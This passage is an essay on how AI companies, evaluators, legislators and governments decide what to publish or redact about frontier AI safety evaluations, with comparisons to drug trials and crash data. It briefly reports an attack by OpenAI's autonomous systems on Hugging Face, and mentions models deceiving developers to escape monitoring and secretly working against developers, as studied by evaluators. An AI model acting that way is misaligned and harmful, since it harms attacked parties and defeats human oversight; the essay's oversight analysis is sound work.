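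Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made those findings hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is harder to classify than the ones METR had judged in March. White described the information as highly commercially sensitive, which is an ordinary business reason. She also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down. Anyone who thinks the field is moving too fast has a safety reason not to publish research methods that would speed up everyone else. But Anthropic would want to remove the same passages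 even if it cared only about staying ahead.

This reason also justifies withholding some kinds of evidence much better than others. A training method could plainly help a rival, but a rough summary of how much each obstacle seemed to be slowing the research might not. However, METR's difficulty in describing some of the redactions suggests that safe summaries were not always possible.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

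METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it told the public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in this assessment, because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement.

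The private version gave a rather different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

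The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed the mark. It is hard to see how the words "just below two" would have helped a competitor. Anthropic had reworded the point instead of cutting it, so no redaction mark alerted readers to the change. Only someone with both versions and permission to compare them could have found the difference.

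Anthropic's factor of two compares the speed of research with and without AI. METR's main estimate compares how fast models have improved recently with how fast they improved in an earlier period, whatever the cause. The two numbers should rise and fall together, but a finding that models are improving twice as fast does not by itself prove that AI has doubled the speed of research.

The difference in wording bears on a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration"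 appeared to have been crossed. A company has some incentive to say that a number near such a threshold is below it, and an outside reader of the private text can tell the public how close the number was.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access to his company too. He made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

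The terms vary between the four. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

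If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

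NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. This may well deter employees with serious complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

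OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

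The second restriction could change a report's conclusion as well as shorten the report. In the November assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to use data from unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be explained by steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an internal one, its public report could include only the result for the released models.

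Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A dispute over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI and can then move up to the company's executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. But everyone who hears the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its foundation, and none of them answers to the public, who would otherwise read the redacted passages.

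| Agreement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; unconfirmed information from employees | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
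| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Transluce's agreement includes a right to redact "other non-public information", which is much broader than Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. Apollo's agreement comes closer to their recommendation in one respect, because it explicitly rules out removing a finding for being unfavourable. However, OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence that made an unfavourable finding convincing, leaving Apollo to report a conclusion that readers could dismiss as unsupported.

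METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrower subject than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of them as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it is not equivalent to the other three evaluators' work as a source of independent public information about OpenAI's risks.

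Readers have had to piece these terms together from blog posts, news reports and social media threads. A shared standard could help. AEF-1, the standard behind SecureBio's rules, comes from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum and covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in the final report. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare agreements before deciding how much to trust a report, and a company would find it harder to hide that it had insisted on unusually strict terms.

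## What the law requires and what governments keep secret

An outside evaluator's rights come from a contract, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign. Legislators have begun to require some reporting. Their laws specify what a company must publish and on what grounds it may remove passages, but they seldom let anyone outside the company read what was removed.

### California's SB 53

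California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) quotes his office's description of it as the first law of its kind in the country. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

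When one of these large companies releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

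The cyber part of this definition is narrow. A model that helps a human criminal break into a bank does not seem to meet it, because the human is directing the attack. A company that tests how much its model helps human hackers therefore arguably does not have to publish a summary of the results.

A company may redact the documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. These grounds do not include embarrassment or contracts with other companies, although Anthropic's own policy accepts such contracts as a reason for removing text. But much of what happens inside an AI company counts as a trade secret.

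In the published version, the company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties are useful, but the law appoints nobody to check the justifications. When METR checked five of Anthropic's redactions in March 2026, it thought the labels on two were wrong or incomplete. It could tell only because it had read the redacted passages.

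A company can also avoid having to explain a redaction by leaving the result out of its summary, since SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may deter the worst omissions, but a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

SB 53 does not give anyone the right to read the unredacted text. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law's penalty clause, for up to $1 million per violation, and would presumably demand the original during an investigation or lawsuit. Developers must keep the original for five years, so it should still exist. Readers, journalists and evaluators who think a redaction is unjustified can complain to the attorney general.

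Employees have somewhat better protection. If staff responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents have reasonable cause to think their company has broken the law, it may not stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. Such a violation could include an improper redaction. The protection covers employees, so METR's staff at Anthropic would probably not qualify, even though they have desks there and may have read the same documents.

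Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Large companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office is to publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

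If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid these tests. It also means the state may never learn of an early warning that appeared only in testing.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

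New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stronger provision than California's SB 53. The public would have received a redacted safety protocol, but the attorney general and state homeland security officials could have requested a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

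The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and issue annual reports. As in California, the attorney general takes companies to court.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Developers must also describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Auditors will presumably need to see some unpublished documents. But a compliance audit is narrower than a review of the evidence. A company can follow every procedure in its framework and still publish a summary that gives readers the wrong idea of what its model can do.

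The European Union separates what officials see from what the public sees. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Most large developers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to send a report on each of its riskiest models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report covers the tests, their results and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The office's copy should be redacted only where national security law requires it. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also generally requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the models.

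The public gets only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. It should describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require it to mark each removal. Californians may therefore learn more about where information was removed, although European officials can read the removed information itself.

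The AI Office can question the developer's judgement, request more documents and evaluate the model itself. Outsiders have to take a slower route, asking the Commission for the full report under the EU's rules on access to documents and going to court if it refuses. The Commission can withhold the report to protect public security, or to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Officials also have a legal duty to keep companies' confidential information secret, so a request for a recent model's full test results would probably fail.

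### Nuclear information is secret from the start

All these laws are written for cases where a company holds the results and decides what to reveal. But the US government may control information about nuclear weapons before the company has seen it.

Ordinary classification applies to information that the US government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further by treating all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", regardless of who produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the rule could cover a weapon design that a physicist works out at home, and perhaps one that a chatbot writes for a user.

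Nobody knows how far the courts would enforce this rule. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

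Secrecy rules make it very hard for an AI company to run a nuclear evaluation alone. To check a model's answer about weapon design, testers need to know the correct answer, which is secret. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may be secret too. Anthropic therefore left the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The two formed a partnership in February 2024, and government specialists with security clearances tested Claude models in a classified setting.

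Anthropic did not publish the results of these tests, according to its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Like a reader of a redacted risk report, Anthropic had to trust conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. It could not have published the details, and no outside evaluator without a clearance could have checked them.

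The partnership did produce a safeguard that Anthropic could discuss, a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic developed it with the NNSA and announced it in August 2025. In preliminary tests it was right 96% of the time. That figure does not show how much the model itself knows about building a bomb, which the classified tests were meant to measure.

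Secrecy is easier to defend for nuclear evaluations than for almost any other AI testing, because updating a model does not make a weapon design harmless, and the government has kept experts and secure facilities for this work for decades. But secrecy also prevents the public from telling a reassuring result from a bad one. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code changes that, since both make allowances for national security.

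### What government institutes publish

Most government testing of AI models is less secret than this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They share results with the developers and publish some.

AISI has varied how much it discloses about its tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models, including tests of chemistry, biology and cyber skills, but identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The public could see roughly what leading models could do, but not which company had made each one. Later that year, AISI and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on pre-release tests of two named models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

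CAISI has been especially open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, which found that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack and more willing to follow malicious requests. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking for access or agreeing to conditions. American companies that give an institute access to an unreleased model can stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to be discreet.

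Governments sometimes will not say whether a test took place. In January 2026 a British MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Naming the companies that cooperate would hardly help an attacker, but it could embarrass the others.

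In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models. Three months later, White wrote to the chair of a Commons committee on Anthropic's behalf that the company valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it.

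Semafor reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework and that prominent organisations on the left and right jointly asked for its release. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or when it would warn the public.

Parliament has had trouble questioning the British institute too. On 7 September 2026 Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to AISI's director to press for a meeting he had first requested in July. He asked for an answer by 15 September. A committee can hear sensitive evidence in private, so the need to protect test results does not explain a two-month delay in arranging a date.

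### Shared guidance on withholding results

The institutes are also trying to agree on how to test and report. AISI and CAISI belong to a ten-member network of government bodies that includes Canada, Japan, Kenya and the EU. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, held as the network completed its first guidance document.

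*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that software grades, often with the help of another model. It advises evaluators to record every change they make while trying to bring out a model's best performance, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, which are among the tests most likely to produce something dangerous.

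Canada's guidance on what evaluators should share, discussed earlier, covers such results more directly. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who must fix the model. It advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from anything they share about a jailbreak, since even a harmless-looking description of a test may reveal the technique. It also advises them to disclose their relationship with the company whose model they tested.

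ISED suggests that the network's members receive jailbreak methods and keep the secret test questions. They are reasonable candidates because they do not sell models. However, the guidance is a non-binding blog post, and it does not include a procedure for an evaluator who disagrees with an institute about what to withhold. An institute that depends on companies for access should also disclose that relationship.

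### When the US government finds a software flaw

Governments have a reason to keep some dangerous findings secret that AI companies and evaluators do not have. An intelligence agency that knows of an unpatched software flaw can use it to spy on an adversary, but only while the flaw stays secret. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed.

The United States weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The process covers flaws that are new to the government and not publicly known. An agency that finds or acquires one reports it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to object to the reporting agency's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. Disagreements they cannot settle go to a board with members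 from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA, Homeland Security and Commerce.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement, and what would happen to American companies if the government's knowledge of it came out. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The charter favours disclosure in most cases but allows for agreements with foreign governments or private companies that prevent it.

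Outsiders can do little to check whether the board follows this preference. For the year to September 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses. A vendor cannot appeal a decision to keep a flaw in its product secret, because it does not know about the decision.

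Secrecy can also fail. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told the company only in early 2017, after learning that someone had obtained its attack tools. Microsoft issued a patch in March. The NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, EternalBlue, became public in April. Many people still had not installed the patch in May, so the WannaCry attack was able to use EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

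An AI company that finds a flaw can still report it directly to the vendor. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if a model found a new flaw during a CAISI test, the finding would presumably enter the government's process for deciding whether to disclose it. A bug that Anthropic's testers could quickly report to the vendor might therefore stay secret for a year or more if government testers found it instead.

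### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

The METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic has become a test of whether legislators can see a redacted result. On 27 November 2026, Byrne asked Anthropic for the full report. The company had until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction separately (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

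In her reply for Anthropic on 4 December, White cited commercial sensitivity for all the redactions and declined to provide the report or the missing passages. A separate reason for each redaction would have let the committee see whether commercial sensitivity explained some better than others.

Byrne answered that a company can have a reason to keep information from the public and still show it to a committee in confidence. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He gave the company until 11 December to provide a confidential copy.

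His distinction is sound. Competitors would learn nothing from a document that a few MPs read in a locked room, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions does not by itself justify refusing a confidential copy. The company might reasonably worry that the document would leak or that the committee would later publish it. In 2018 another Commons committee compelled an American businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published many of them.

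The committee may not be able to compel Anthropic to hand over the passages. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a company whose headquarters and records are in another country. Anthropic could offer a compromise, such as letting members read the passages without keeping copies, or having METR brief them in private.

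### Auditors under the White House Accord

The US government is relying on a voluntary agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting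 of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires their findings to be published or limits what a company may remove from them. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and that contract will determine whether the public learns anything from the audit.

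## Why the deciders may withhold too much or too little

Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, and the auditor may hope for another contract. Everyone else who decides what to publish about dangerous capabilities also has something to gain or lose. These interests suggest which way each decider is likely to err, though they don't prove that any decision was wrong.

### Companies that publish their own results

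An AI company has reasons to hide a result that could lead to regulation, a lawsuit or a fall in its share price. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the company's economic research team. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR.

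OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* reports that OpenAI's economists have also published an unwelcome estimate that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI. That is evidence against a blanket ban on bad news, though outsiders can't tell what else the team wrote. No attacker could use a forecast of job losses, so if OpenAI did withhold any, it was not to protect the public from misuse.

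Seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers gave the *Financial Times* a similar account in April 2025, describing tougher vetting of papers, according to the extract on Slashdot. Three of the former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share work that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. *Gemini Above All*, published by ITdaily, reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in competitors' models to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind responded that it still shares a lot of research. If companies do withhold findings about faults in each other's models, the public loses a useful check, because rivals have both the skill and the motive to find those faults.

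Companies can also publish late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, apparently breaking a promise to governments (Fortune, 2025). Google said this was because the release was experimental. It published a short report in April, after people had been using the model for weeks.

The testimony collected in *On closed-door AI safety research* is more mixed. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company published most of its research on existential risk, but thought he might be better than his colleagues at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects. A former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. A lead researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally very free to publish but had to weigh the effort involved. The essay suggests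 that a company might hide a safety technique because it wants to be known as the only safe developer, or because the technique is too expensive for it to use. It also suggests that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

A company sometimes gains by making its product look dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI described it as an experiment in responsible disclosure and released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Observers made the same accusation when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A company can sincerely fear a model and still enjoy the attention, so checking whether anyone else has confirmed the danger is more useful than guessing at the company's motives.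 The academic study ExploitBench verified that Mythos Preview could write working exploits, so hype alone cannot explain Anthropic's claims.

### Evaluators, security firms, researchers and governments

An outside evaluator needs the company's cooperation and sometimes its money. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), companies can greatly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information, and the public rarely sees the contracts for these assessments.

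OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Nobody showed that the money changed a score, but contributors who did not know about it could not take it into account.

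A security firm usually gains from publicity, so it may disclose too much or too soon. In 2016 a firm called MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, rather than to St. Jude. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, agreed to pay MedSec an amount that depended on the profits, and then published a report on the flaws. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, defended the decision by saying that St. Jude would otherwise have hidden the problem. MedSec did have a real warning to give, since US regulators confirmed in January 2017 that there were flaws in the transmitter patients used at home.

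Researchers need publications. One DeepMind scientist told the *Financial Times* that a ban on publishing was a "career killer". The bird flu researcher Ron Fouchier first described his virus as probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. When it seemed his paper might be redacted, he stressed that ferrets infected through the air did not die of the virus, and he blamed the press for exaggerating. He may have believed both statements, but they also helped him draw attention to his work and then publish it.

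A government may want to keep a software flaw secret so its spies can use it. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about and exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The agency denied it. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then acknowledged that disclosing a flaw could deprive the government of intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack, but he opposed building a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws.

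### Drug trials that disappeared

These cases reveal motives but don't show how much those motives distort the public record. Measuring the distortion requires a complete set of results to compare with the published ones. Medicine has such a set because drug companies seeking US approval must report their main trials, including the failures, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used these files in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which together involved 12,564 patients.

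| The FDA's judgement | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, showed this. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the complete results did, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

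Journals published eleven trials with negative or questionable results in a form that suggested success, so a search for missing papers would have found only some of the problem. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" had a similar but milder effect on readers who could not see its private estimate.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that reporting had improved when they updated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. Between the two groups of trials, companies had come under pressure to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required them to report results. The study covers few drugs and can't prove that these changes caused the improvement. Even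 after the changes, none of the five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, appeared in a journal.

Like drug companies, AI companies test their own products and profit from some results more than others. They may have even more control over what is published, because they publish their reports themselves. Turner's group could not tell whether drug companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but no journal editor shares responsibility for what a system card leaves out.

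But the direction of the bias is harder to predict for AI. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed. An AI company could be tempted either to understate a high score for finding software flaws or to boast about it, because the score may alarm a regulator and impress a customer. The 32% figure can't be applied to AI evaluations either, because no regulator holds a complete file of the tests that companies have run. The reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office provide some of this information, but each company writes its own and could leave out an informal test whose result it did not like.

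### Crash data in the driverless-car industry

Drug companies held back results that made their products look worse. Makers of driverless cars also hold back safety information, in their case because it is valuable. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023, from different organisations, who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes.

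All twelve saw the benefits of sharing. One called it crazy how many test cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Yet most were unwilling to make their own data public, because the records could reveal four things:

1. How the company defines a dangerous situation.
2. How it builds and trains its software.
3. Where its cars are most likely to fail.
4. Who might be legally responsible for an accident.

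Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that privacy, which companies often cite as a reason not to share street recordings, was a solvable problem and perhaps only an excuse. Most of the people interviewed worked at companies that already blurred faces, and some used stronger protections. Competition mattered more than privacy. One company employed 600 to 700 people just to label data, and an interviewee compared data to gold because it helps a company reach the market first.

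The study shows that competition and fear of liability can keep safety information private even when releasing it would pose no information hazard, since crash records are of little use to an attacker. AI companies have the same two motives. The interviews also suggest that better technology for sharing data safely won't be enough if companies do not want to share.

The study is limited evidence, even about cars. The researchers found the twelve people through their own professional networks, and interviews about attitudes cannot measure how much information a company withheld or whether anyone was hurt as a result. AI companies also publish far more about their failures than a reader of these interviews would expect. One example is Anthropic's admission about its missing weapons filters.

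### Do the published reports support their conclusions?

Even when a company publishes its scores, readers may not be able to tell why it considers the model safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company still concluded that o3 had not yet crossed its "high risk" threshold, and it did not explain what score would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice biology tests but did not compare them with human performance. Anthropic reported thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

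Stein-Perlman also thought companies' tests understated what their models could do. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran the test and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic had warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but he wanted to know why. DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts. Other researchers who repeated some of Meta's cyber tests raised one score from 5% to 100%.

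One reader of the essay defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does, so a good score may be weak evidence of real danger. Another asked who should decide what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that better tests would change many of the companies' decisions. He chose his examples of poor testing to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it was. Companies have since replaced all the models involved.

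His main request still seems reasonable. A company can explain which result would worry it without giving an attacker anything useful. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell a careful judgement from a threshold the company moved after the results came in.

Cotra wants companies and evaluators to go further and publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She gives three benefits. AI companies would learn in detail what safety methods their rivals use, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

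The first benefit she names is that competitors would learn from published evidence. She wants that to happen, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment because competitors could learn from it. The two positions are compatible only if someone can separate methods that make AI safer from methods that make research faster, and some methods do both.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as she could. That is a useful standard for any redacted report, but METR's November assessment did not meet it.

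### What companies give in return for secrecy

Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. That gives him reason to distrust a company's control over publication. Yet he and his colleagues argue that publication alone cannot establish whether an AI company is safe, because many important details are legitimately confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation.

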